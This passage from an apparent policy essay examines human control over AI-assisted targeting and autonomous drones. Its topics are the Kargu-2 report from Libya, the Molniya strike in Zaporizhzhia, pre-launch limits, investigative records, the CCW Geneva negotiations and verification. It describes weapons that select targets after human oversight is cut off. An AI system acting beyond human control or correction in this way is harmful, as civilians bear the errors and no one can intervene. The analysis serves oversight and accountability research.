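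Targeting systems should also enforce a firm limit on the age of information. The reported alerts in the American database warned commanders but did not stop them. A stronger design would block any target with expired information until someone supplied a fresh source, and allow exceptions only if a named officer recorded the reason. The block would be inconvenient at the start of a war, when commanders have the most unchecked targets and most want to skip it.

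**Authority to refuse** means that a reviewer can stop a strike without first proving that the target is civilian. Doubt should be enough to suspend the strike until someone resolves the question. The officers in +972's account had little of this authority if they had to treat Lavender's markings as orders. The analyst who recognised the school apparently had no effective authority to refuse, because the finding did not remove the building from the target list. Armies would also have to protect reviewers' careers, since few people keep refusing if they are reprimanded each time for causing delays.

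An army could check whether human review works by recording **how often reviewers refuse recommended targets**. Suppose independent tests show that 10% of recommendations are wrong, but reviewers refuse only 1%. Even if every refusal is correct, they catch at most one mistake in ten. Comparing refusal rates across reviewers, units and times of day would also reveal when pressure for targets was turning approval into a formality.

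The random overrider in the table shows that a high refusal rate doesn't prove good judgment. An army could test its reviewers by adding known false targets to their queue, with a separate safeguard to prevent attacks on them. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 such cases, commanders have some evidence that human review catches mistakes of that kind. They would still need to investigate a sample of real strikes afterwards, including those nobody complained about, because the planted cases contain only mistakes somebody has already thought of.

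## Drones that choose targets without a link to their operator: Libya and Ukraine

The officers who approved targets in Gaza and Iran could refuse them, but nobody can refuse a drone's choice of target if it was launched without a radio link to its operator or enemy jamming has cut the link. Armies want drones that can attack without a link because jamming defeats so many of those that need one. The two best-known reports of drones choosing their own targets come from Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2026, and the evidence from Ukraine is much better.

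### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognised government, supported by Turkey, attacked those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN Security Council (2021) published a report by its Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo. The panel wrote that large armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", of which it gave the Kargu-2 as an example, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers, as had other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives into its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

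UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits Zak Kallenborn and David Hambling with first reporting the passage. The panel did not establish that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time, though headlines suggested this within weeks. The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have had one. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any particular Kargu-2 attack. The panel's sentence about "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's air-defence systems, though The Verge took it to mean his soldiers.

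The panel attributed its account of the fighting to confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media. Readers cannot tell which of these supported the sentence on the Kargu-2. Turkey was among the states that gave the panel no answers or few details about arms supplies.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drones attacked autonomously and stressed "a manual operator pressing a button", The EurAsian Times reported. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the claim and said the Turkish forces' procedure for giving the final order was unambiguous, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

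These denials are hard to reconcile with STM's advertising. The company had said that the Kargu-2 uses onboard machine learning against targets including vehicles and people. In 2025, STM called a later version, with a new seeker that homes in on radio signals, "fully autonomous". But STM's advertising is meant to sell drones, and a 2025 test of the new seeker is weak evidence about what a Libyan or Turkish crew did in 2020.

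Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces for law students an analysis from The Verge that quotes two experts. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald's reading is safer. He also pointed out that artillery and rockets struck in the same battle, so a burnt-out lorry would not show which weapon had hit it.

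Kallenborn explained that the question may never be settled because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target. The settings differ, but only the people who launched the drones are likely to have a record of them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that nobody had picked the drone's final target.

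Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would look for something like a propane tank. It never reached a tank; according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building.

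Software is better evidence than a missing antenna that a drone chose its target. Some drones in this war have no antenna because they trail an optical fibre back to their operator or fly to fixed coordinates. The computer's memory was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it contained terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object that the drone would recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own but denied selling it in Russia.

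However, the reporters saw wreckage only from two drones other than the one that killed three people, and the analysis comes from one side in the war. The evidence that drones of this type could choose targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that this one did on this flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, wrote more cautiously that it "may be" Russia's first use of a drone that relied entirely on its own software to choose a target and detonate.

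In Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026), the researcher Anna Nadibaidze argues that talk of "killer robots" misses what matters about the strike. Such talk can hide how much people had decided beforehand. People sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, normally a civilian object with civilians around it, and trained the software to look for propane tanks. Even a perfect hit on a tank could easily have killed people. Whether the drone was autonomous is also arguable, because the tanks at one chosen petrol station might count as a "specific target group" under US policy, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

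### How much the drones do by themselves

Drones that choose their own targets are still unusual. According to Meduza, both sides widely use software that takes over for the last part of an attack, after the operator chooses a target on the video and the drone locks on to it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish their mission after jamming cuts the link, 24 Kanal's *Even Though the Russians Are Jamming Communications* reported. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Bondar estimated that such autonomy raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

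Software can also find the target before the pilot does. Martyshchenko's *Found and Struck* quotes a description of AI picking out a target from a kilometre away and marking it with a square, when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot approving that target has little independent basis for disagreeing with the software, much like the officers who approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds.

Both armies are now also testing drones that choose targets without an operator. Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine was running its own tests in occupied Crimea. A Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash said that Russia was already using the autonomous Molniya widely in Zaporizhzhia, according to *Russia Is Using Autonomous Molniya Drones with Artificial Intelligence on a Mass Scale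 in Zaporizhzhia* (Kostenko, 2026), published three days before the petrol station strike. The New York Times called the system experimental. Both descriptions may be right, because an army can use a weapon widely while its engineers are still working out what the software does.

Engineers can load new software without rebuilding the aircraft, so it can reach the front quickly. Developers in this war commonly talk of answering an enemy countermeasure within weeks. Much less is public about who approves the changes. Ukraine's defence ministry approves drone models for service, but neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published what tests a target recogniser must pass or who may add new kinds of target to its list. Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. When updates come this quickly, deciding which ones need a fresh review would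 be harder than it is for Britain's three military lawyers.

### Limits set before launch

If nobody can intervene during the flight, the commander has to control the drone beforehand, mainly by setting the permitted area, the time window, the class of target and the rule for breaking off. The ICRC recommended similar limits in 2021, and also recommended using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group in Geneva listed as conditions a defined perimeter, mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change, and timely deactivation. A drone with no antenna cannot receive an order to deactivate, so it could meet the deactivation condition only through a rule in its own software.

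Some of these settings are much more reliable than others. As the X-62A flights suggested, a simple monitor can enforce the area and the time window, but not the class of target. A rule for breaking off an attack is reliable if its trigger is easy to measure, such as how long the link has been down, but not if it depends on recognising civilians.

The commander's knowledge of the area also gets older during the flight, and it starts to do so at the last look, not at launch. By the end of the window, civilians could have arrived from as far away as:

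distance = speed × (time from last look to launch + length of window)

Suppose a commander plans to launch the tank-hunting munition from earlier sections over open desert. The last look is ten minutes before launch, and the window is 20 minutes. Vehicles there can travel at about 30 kilometres per hour on soft sand, so they could cover about 15 kilometres between the last look and the end of the window. The last look showed no civilians in the search area or within 20 kilometres of it.

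Jamming cuts the link five minutes after launch, and the tanks then drive out of the area. The munition turns back at the boundary, finds nothing else to attack and disarms itself when its time runs out. Nobody could have recalled it, but the limits held without a recall because instruments could enforce them and civilians were too far away to arrive before the time ran out.

Suppose the commander uses the same settings over farmland with a main road, where traffic moves at 60 kilometres per hour. Vehicles could arrive from 30 kilometres away, but the last look covered only the search area and five kilometres around it. Twelve minutes after launch, ten lorries carrying families away from shelling enter the area, and the commander sees them on another drone's video. The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the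 civilian harm would be excessive, but the commander cannot do so because the munition's link has been down for seven minutes.

If the recogniser mistakes one lorry in 100 for a tank, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it misidentifies at least one of the ten lorries is about 10%. The chance rises to about 72% if the lorries have canvas covers and the munition runs the badly retrained software from the British example, which mistakes 12% of covered lorries for tanks.

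The families could die even if the recogniser correctly identifies a tank, because the lorries might be passing it at that moment. The munition would have stayed within its limits on area, time and target, but the commander had judged the likely harm to civilians on the assumption that the road would be empty, and nobody could revise that judgment.

A ten-minute window would have closed before the lorries arrived. A rule to break off after 30 seconds without a link would also have protected them, but an enemy could then defeat every munition by jamming it, which autonomy was supposed to prevent. The ten-minute window is the better compromise, although the army would need more launches to search for the same length of time. On a busy road, any useful window may be too long, and the commander should then use a weapon that somebody can still call off.

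### What an investigator needs

After a strike like this, an investigator has to find out whether the recogniser made a mistake, the commander set poor limits or the drone went outside them. The investigator could answer most of these questions with four records.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Does it survive if the drone explodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the software in use was the one that testers and lawyers had examined | Yes, if the launch crew logged it |
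| Mission settings | What limits applied, and whether they were sensible | Yes, if the crew kept a copy |
| Name of the approving person | Who can explain the limits and the information behind them | Yes, if the order was in writing |
| Sensor record | What was in front of the camera and how the software classified it | Usually only if the drone sent it before impact or had a protected recorder |

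Only the sensor record has to come from the drone. An army can save the other three before launch with almost no effort, so it has little excuse for lacking them afterwards. If the software keeps learning in use, a version number is not enough, and the crew would need to save a copy of the model just before launch. GIGA (2026), an overview from a German research institute, warns that tactical commanders cannot determine how such models have changed since training.

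In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned as much as they did partly by luck, because some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and their makers had not locked the data. The published findings do not include a recording of the fatal drone's last seconds or the name of anyone who approved its mission. Future investigators may find less, because armies have a good reason to encrypt this data. An enemy who captures a readable drone can study how to fool it. The launch records would then matter even more, but the side that carried out the strike holds them.

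In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state, much like an airliner's flight recorder. The US Senate's June 2026 defence bill also covers records of target selection. Neither proposal fully solves the problem of protecting a recorder that sits next to a warhead, because armour heavy enough to do so would be a serious burden on a small, cheap drone.

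A drone could instead transmit one still image and the software's classification of it just before impact. This would answer the investigator's main question with very little data, but jamming might block the message, and a signal can reveal a drone meant to stay hidden. The drones over Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing. Another drone's video could show the impact, but not why the software chose that target. But engineers with the exact software version could run it on similar images to see whether it made the same mistake.

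Investigators also need to know that nobody altered the launch records after the strike. Before launch, an army could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each settings file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The outside body would learn nothing about the mission from the fingerprint, but investigators could use it to detect later tampering.

### Combat as a test

In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology body, launched a scheme called Test in Ukraine. Foreign companies send new weapons, Ukrainian forces try them at the front, and the companies receive reports on how they performed. The case for testing this way is strong in some respects. No test range can fully reproduce the jamming, mud, smoke and decoys of this war, and a real enemy tries harder to defeat a weapon than most red teams do. Performance in combat is therefore excellent evidence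 of whether a drone can navigate and stay on course under jamming. A country under invasion can also reasonably argue that more of its people would die if it waited for better tests.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that these same battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Testing such drones in combat exposes civilians near the front to a trial they have not agreed to join. A recognition error that would hit a mock-up on a test range may kill people at a petrol station in a city. The law of war does not forbid using a weapon for the first time in combat, but commanders must take feasible precautions, and it is hard to justify discovering a fault in combat that a range test could have revealed.

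Armies also tend to underestimate the error rate of autonomous drones in combat, because they see a larger share of the proper hits than of the wrong ones. In an invented example, an army launches 1,000 autonomous drones, of which 700 hit proper targets, 50 hit something else and 250 hit nothing. Other drones are already watching many of the enemy's tanks, so the army sees 60% of the proper hits but only 10% of the wrong ones. It therefore records 420 proper hits and five wrong ones, an error rate of about 1.2%. The true rate is 50 in 750, or about 6.7%.

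The deaths in Zaporizhzhia became known because they happened in a city where Ukrainian investigators could collect the wreckage. Nobody has reported deaths from Ukraine's tests in Crimea. This is mildly reassuring, since Russia would have reason to publicise any such deaths. But Russian investigators would first have to recognise that a drone had chosen its own target. Frequent software updates weaken the evidence further, as they did for the X-62A.

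Armies could test a recogniser with much of the realism of combat by running it in the background on drones that both sides already fly, whose operators choose the target. It would record what it would have attacked but have no control over the weapon. Engineers would then compare this record with the operators' choices and investigate each disagreement, including every tractor or bus that the recogniser would have attacked and the operator left alone. Operators make mistakes too, so their choices would not be a perfect standard. But a recogniser that often picks out civilian vehicles on these flights will be no safer when the link to the operator is lost.

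## The Geneva talks: human control as an international rule

No international rule specified how much control the commander in the farmland example had to keep over the munition after launch. States have discussed such a rule in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

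In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The elements are not binding, but they are the best guide to what human control could require as an international duty, because the United States, Russia, China and the states that want a treaty all accepted them.

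### The draft text, stage by stage

The experts worked from a draft called the rolling text, which their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers every stage of a weapon's life. Delegations changed it considerably over the next nine months, and Austria complained that a few had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The December wording is therefore better evidence of what the group discussed than of what it adopted.

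The December text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, so the definition covers the tank-hunting munition. An earlier draft, which the campaign group Article 36 (2025) discusses, covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets. The later wording is narrower, because it might exclude a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified. The group at the Geneva talks agreed on a definition in September, which the United States called one of the group's two main advances.

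The most important rule for designers prohibits the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Under the December text, states were also to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. Some states had rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought that "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the elements cover the use of an unlawful weapon more clearly than building or selling one.

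Delegations also disagreed over four adjectives. An earlier draft had called for effects that were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using a weapon. The phrase was missing in December, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. The July draft restored the four qualities, but as requirements for how the weapon works rather than for its effects. They would matter a great deal to an investigator, since a designer who must make a weapon traceable has a reason to give it a data recorder.

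The December text calls for evaluation that includes realistic simulations of the weapon's use. The July draft added "variable" environments, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The December text sets no error rate or number of trials, and France said after the adoption that the group still had to work out the technical characteristics of tests. An army that tested its munition only in the desert could plausibly claim to have followed the December text.

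States largely agree that lawyers should review a new weapon before it is used, but they have not agreed on reviews of modified weapons. The December text called for a new review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. That would probably have covered the British example of the recogniser that learned to mistake covered lorries for tanks. But the United States and France listed such reviews among the issues the group had not settled.

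The limits on use caused the most argument. Under the December text, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person, and that it can be deactivated in time "and/or" deactivate itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone without a radio link could comply by using a timer that disarms its warhead.

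By the last week, the chair had dropped the limit on the number of attacks. Norway and Nigeria wanted it back. The limit makes no difference for a munition that can strike only once, but a drone with six missiles and a faulty recogniser could make the same mistake six times. Norway suggested that a person should have to reauthorise such a weapon after a set number of attacks.

Israel wanted the list of limits to apply only "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard the limits as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, and argued that they were already so general that making them optional would make them meaningless. The chair chose an opening sentence that, in Norway's words, "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". After the report was adopted, Panama said that it lacked some practical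 guidance on applying human judgment and control, and France said that it lacked the limit on weapons changing their own missions, among other elements.

Training was less controversial. The December text calls for instructions, understandable controls and training in what the weapon can and cannot do in the expected conditions. In September the chair softened a related duty because nobody can guarantee that a person understands a weapon. The revised wording was that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood". The chair's reason is fair, but this wording would let an army comply by issuing a clear manual, even if its commanders never read it.

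The accountability section says that responsibility stays with states and people and cannot pass to machines. It also says states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law, but the December text does not require weapons to record what they detected. Because the mechanisms are internal, outsiders would not see the results. France included the practical side of accountability among the work still to be finished.

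### Why the order of the words mattered

During the final week, delegations spent hours debating whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the second version because the first could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only the judgment, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" attached to both words. According to the American statement afterwards, the adopted report uses "control and human judgment". Italy added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly.

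A harder disagreement was over when people must judge whether an attack is lawful. The chair proposed that people could exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that it will comply with the law. Norway feared that a judgment made before the weapon was activated would then be enough, although the law requires attackers to take constant care and to reconsider when circumstances change. Norway wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgments.

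Singapore objected to similar wording from Ireland, using the example of air defence. It argued that a threat may arrive within seconds, so nobody could intervene meaningfully while the system is working, and that requiring people to be able to intervene throughout would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that people would need this ability only when the law required them to make a judgment.

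In the United Nations transcripts of the debate, Pakistan states the issue most clearly. Care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has met the duty even if the weapon could not have been stopped. If it requires capacity, the same commander may have broken the rule by launching that weapon.

### Competing standards and two weapons

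The group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group's main concern is that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will use force. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group, called for predictable technology, accurate information for users, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Article 36 (2024) calls for a ban on any weapon that lacks meaningful human control.

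The ICRC uses the same term but explains it differently. It told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC considers this an existing duty, but it wants two new rules to support it. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. To illustrate the second rule, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon with a stored description of that bus could strike it after the soldiers have left.

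The December draft used the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise that most states seeking a treaty could accept. How much control is needed, and when, depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. In the March 2026 session, more than 70 states backed a binding rule based on this term or on "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

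At the same session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that the law already demands human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a fixed standard of control would hinder its forces against enemies who ignored that standard. It also argued that commanders, operators and those who approve weapons remain accountable in any case. By September it had accepted the word "control", but in the version without "human" directly before it.

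Two weapons show where the standards lead to different answers. One is a ship's automatic missile defence on the open sea. The crew switches it on during an attack and can stop it, and it fires only at small, fast objects approaching the ship. A missile that appears 24 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 80 seconds. The other is the tank-hunting munition, launched for 20 minutes over a town whose residents have reportedly fled.

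| Standard | Ship's missile defence | Munition over the town |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Probably met, because the crew knows what the system will attack, where and roughly when | Probably not met, because the commander does not know which vehicle it will hit or who will be nearby |
| Control over effects (ICRC) | Met if the crew can keep the effects within the law | Tanks are acceptable targets, but the town makes the effects hard to limit; a version that targeted people would be banned |
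| Context-appropriate judgement and control | Met by settings chosen beforehand, since there is no time to approve each shot | Could be met with a small area, a short window and a reliable abort command |
| Good faith judgement and care (US) | Met if a trained crew uses it carefully | Could be met if the commander checked the reports and reasonably believed them |

Singapore's example is a good objection to constant control, but all the standards allow the ship's system, so it is a weak objection to human control in general. Any of the standards could also fail to prevent a friendly-fire accident like the Patriot shootdowns, because they mainly concern compliance with the law of war, which does little to protect soldiers from their own side.

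The three positions lead to different judgments about the munition. Suppose residents start to return ten minutes after launch, when jamming has already cut the link. Under the American standard, the commander may have done nothing wrong, because the judgment was honest and careful when it was made. Under Norway's proposal, control was inadequate, because the law now requires a new judgment and nobody can act on it. The ICRC would ask whether the commander should have anticipated the return and chosen a shorter window.

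A commander who ignored fresh reports of civilians would fail the American standard. The Lieber Institute also notes that a loitering munition in a complex urban setting may need more real-time human input than a defence against drones. But the standard depends entirely on the commander's conduct and allows a weapon whose users cannot correct a reasonable mistake. A better rule would require people either to keep a working means of stopping the weapon or to set limits so tight that no foreseeable change could make the attack unlawful before it ended. The ship meets both conditions, but the munition over the town fails the rule as soon as its link is cut, unless its time window is very short.

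### Theories of control

Philosophers have tried to explain how human control over a weapon can be meaningful even when no person fires it directly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

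The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so it should hold fire if a reason to do so appears. The system includes the operators, procedures and institutions around the weapon. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person among the designers and users to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them morally responsible for its effects.

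A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. The munition's commander may fully understand its recogniser, its limits and the moral stakes, which satisfies tracing. But if the recogniser responds only to tanks, a family standing next to a tank does not affect the attack, so tracking fails. A learned system might reliably avoid civilians but fail tracing because nobody in the chain of command understood when it would stop doing so. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, human approval alone is not enough, because an officer who confirms a Lavender recommendation in 20 seconds makes the system only slightly more responsive to reasons.

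The account is less helpful for deciding how responsive a weapon must be, or whose reasons count when a commander's aims conflict with civilians' interests. Engineers can place mannequins beside a tank and test whether a munition breaks off its attack, but they cannot list every reason that might matter in a war. The two conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in a design than as a legal threshold.

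Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats control as a series of judgments by three groups. Designers choose the training data, the learning method and the operator's display. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and set its area, time and targets. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and end its attacks. But designers may make legal choices without a lawyer present, commanders rarely know how a weapon will behave in every setting, and operators get tired, overloaded or too trusting. The analysis concludes that operators may have the least control of the three, although they are usually seen in public debate as the final safeguard.

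Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) concentrates on orders given in advance. It borrows from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive saying which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would state in advance what an autonomous weapon may do in given circumstances. This suits the ship's missile defence well, because the captain can think carefully about when to activate it, and no order given during the attack could be as well considered.

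The comparison with medicine fails once the munition is over the town, because a doctor can interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, but nobody can interpret the orders of a munition without a communications link. The commander can write "do not attack if civilians are near", but the software cannot reliably tell who is a civilian. An advance order therefore lets the commander control the time and place of an attack, but otherwise mostly records what the commander wanted.

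### Does spreading control dilute it?

If designers, officials, commanders and operators all share control, each may have too little of it to matter. Several states raised this worry in the final week. Bangladesh warned against human involvement that was "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria against involvement that was "nominal or ineffective". Britain, by contrast, argued that focusing on one person at one point in a weapon's lifecycle would neglect other important controls.

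One way to test the objection is to list facts that should stop an attack and ask who would learn each one and who could act on it.

| Fact that should stop the attack | Who is likely to know | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser mistakes covered lorries for tanks | Test engineers, before fielding | The approving official or the commander |
| Residents are returning to the town | The commander, after launch | The operator, while the link works |
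| A family is standing beside a real tank | The operator, if the video still works | The operator, while the link works |
| An object approaching the ship is a friendly jet | The jet's crew and other units | The ship's crew |

An operator cannot discover a fault in the training data during a 20-minute flight, so giving the operator sole control would not help with the lorries. Spreading control is useful here, provided the engineers' findings reach someone who can refuse to launch. The same applies to the friendly jet, as the failures of shared data aboard USS Gettysburg showed.

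The objection is stronger when the people who know about a problem have no connection to the people who could act on it. If the link is down, the commander knows that residents are returning but can do nothing, and the people who designed the munition's limits do not know. In the reported history of the Minab school, the analyst who recognised the building could not get it removed from the target list. Adding more people to either chain would not have helped unless they got the information to someone who could act on it.

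People who share control may also be tempted to rely on one another. A commander, for example, may assume that lawyers and testers have already found every problem. Just Security's remedy is for states to specify who exercises judgment, and where and when. For a weapon, a document could name one person for each foreseeable danger who will have both the information and the authority to act. If nobody can be named for a danger, the army should change the weapon's limits or not launch it. The expert group's requirement of a "responsible chain of command" is weaker because it doesn't require anyone to check the chain for gaps.

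### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in the week of 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

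The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September it had asked for several more years, more meetings, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Russia had said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. France was willing to negotiate but ready to accept a weaker outcome.

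The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a report in *The Guardian* that Russian objections had defeated the negotiating mandate. Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States.

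The members instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. They will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Ziegler (2026) reported the outcome under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

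The group previously had to produce only elements of an instrument and must now try to draft the instrument itself, so "collapse" is too strong a word for this result. But the instrument's legal status is undecided, which will probably make the drafting more cautious. A government might accept firm language in a political declaration that it would refuse in a treaty. If it doesn't know which it is drafting, it has good reason to treat every sentence as potentially binding. Any member can still block the text, its legal status or both in 2028.

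States that lose patience could negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did so in the 1990s after the CCW produced only partial restrictions. Most countries joined their 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In September, South Korea and South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving or splitting the talks, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would do much less without the states that build most of them.

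### How could other states check?

The December text encourages states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy, but it does not provide for outside inspection. The United States proposed in September that states share how they apply the law to these weapons, and India wanted a forum to compare how countries carry out the agreed elements. Such exchanges could spread good methods, but each state would be describing its own conduct.

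Inspectors can count missiles or take a chemical sample, but they would have much more trouble telling apart the two drones in the American example, which differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval. Inspectors could compare the software in a random sample of drones with a version the state had declared, but the state could install something else after they left, possibly within minutes. They could also test a drone by showing it a target without approving an attack. An attack would reveal an autonomous mode, but a drone that did not attack might still have one that was switched off.

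Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that verification should focus on records of attacks. For each attack, a state would keep evidence that a person had controlled it and deposit a digital fingerprint of that evidence with a treaty organisation. Inspectors could later ask to see selected records and check them against the fingerprints. The state would not have to reveal its software or most of its operations.

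With random selection, such a system could detect breaches from a small share of the records. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks and 1% of the records show a breach. If inspectors examine 100 records, the chance that they find at least one breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they examine 299, it rises to about 95%. The state could withhold records of its worst attacks, so inspectors would also need to compare the deposited records with wreckage, craters and witness reports.

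A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a record since its deposit, but not that the record was true. For example, a program could have generated the operator's approval automatically. Secrecy is another obstacle, because video from an attack may reveal a sensor's quality or a unit's position. States might accept inspection of records a year or two old, since these would be less useful to an enemy.

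The wording of a future rule will strongly affect how well anyone can check it. "Good faith" depends on what a commander believed, which outsiders can seldom establish. "Context-appropriate" control lets a state argue that its context was special. A maximum flight time or search area is much easier to check against a mission file. A ban on targeting people might sometimes be checkable too. A target list like the one recovered from a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would be strong evidence of a breach if it included people. Armies can encrypt such lists, but inspectors with a working captured drone could place mannequins in front of its camera and see what it did.

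## Who answers for an unlawful strike

An autonomous weapon will probably one day hit something the law protects, whatever rule the Geneva talks produce. Most of the law that would then apply predates such weapons. An American attack on a hospital in 2015, in which people made every decision, helps show how that law treats human error.

### Kunduz, 2015

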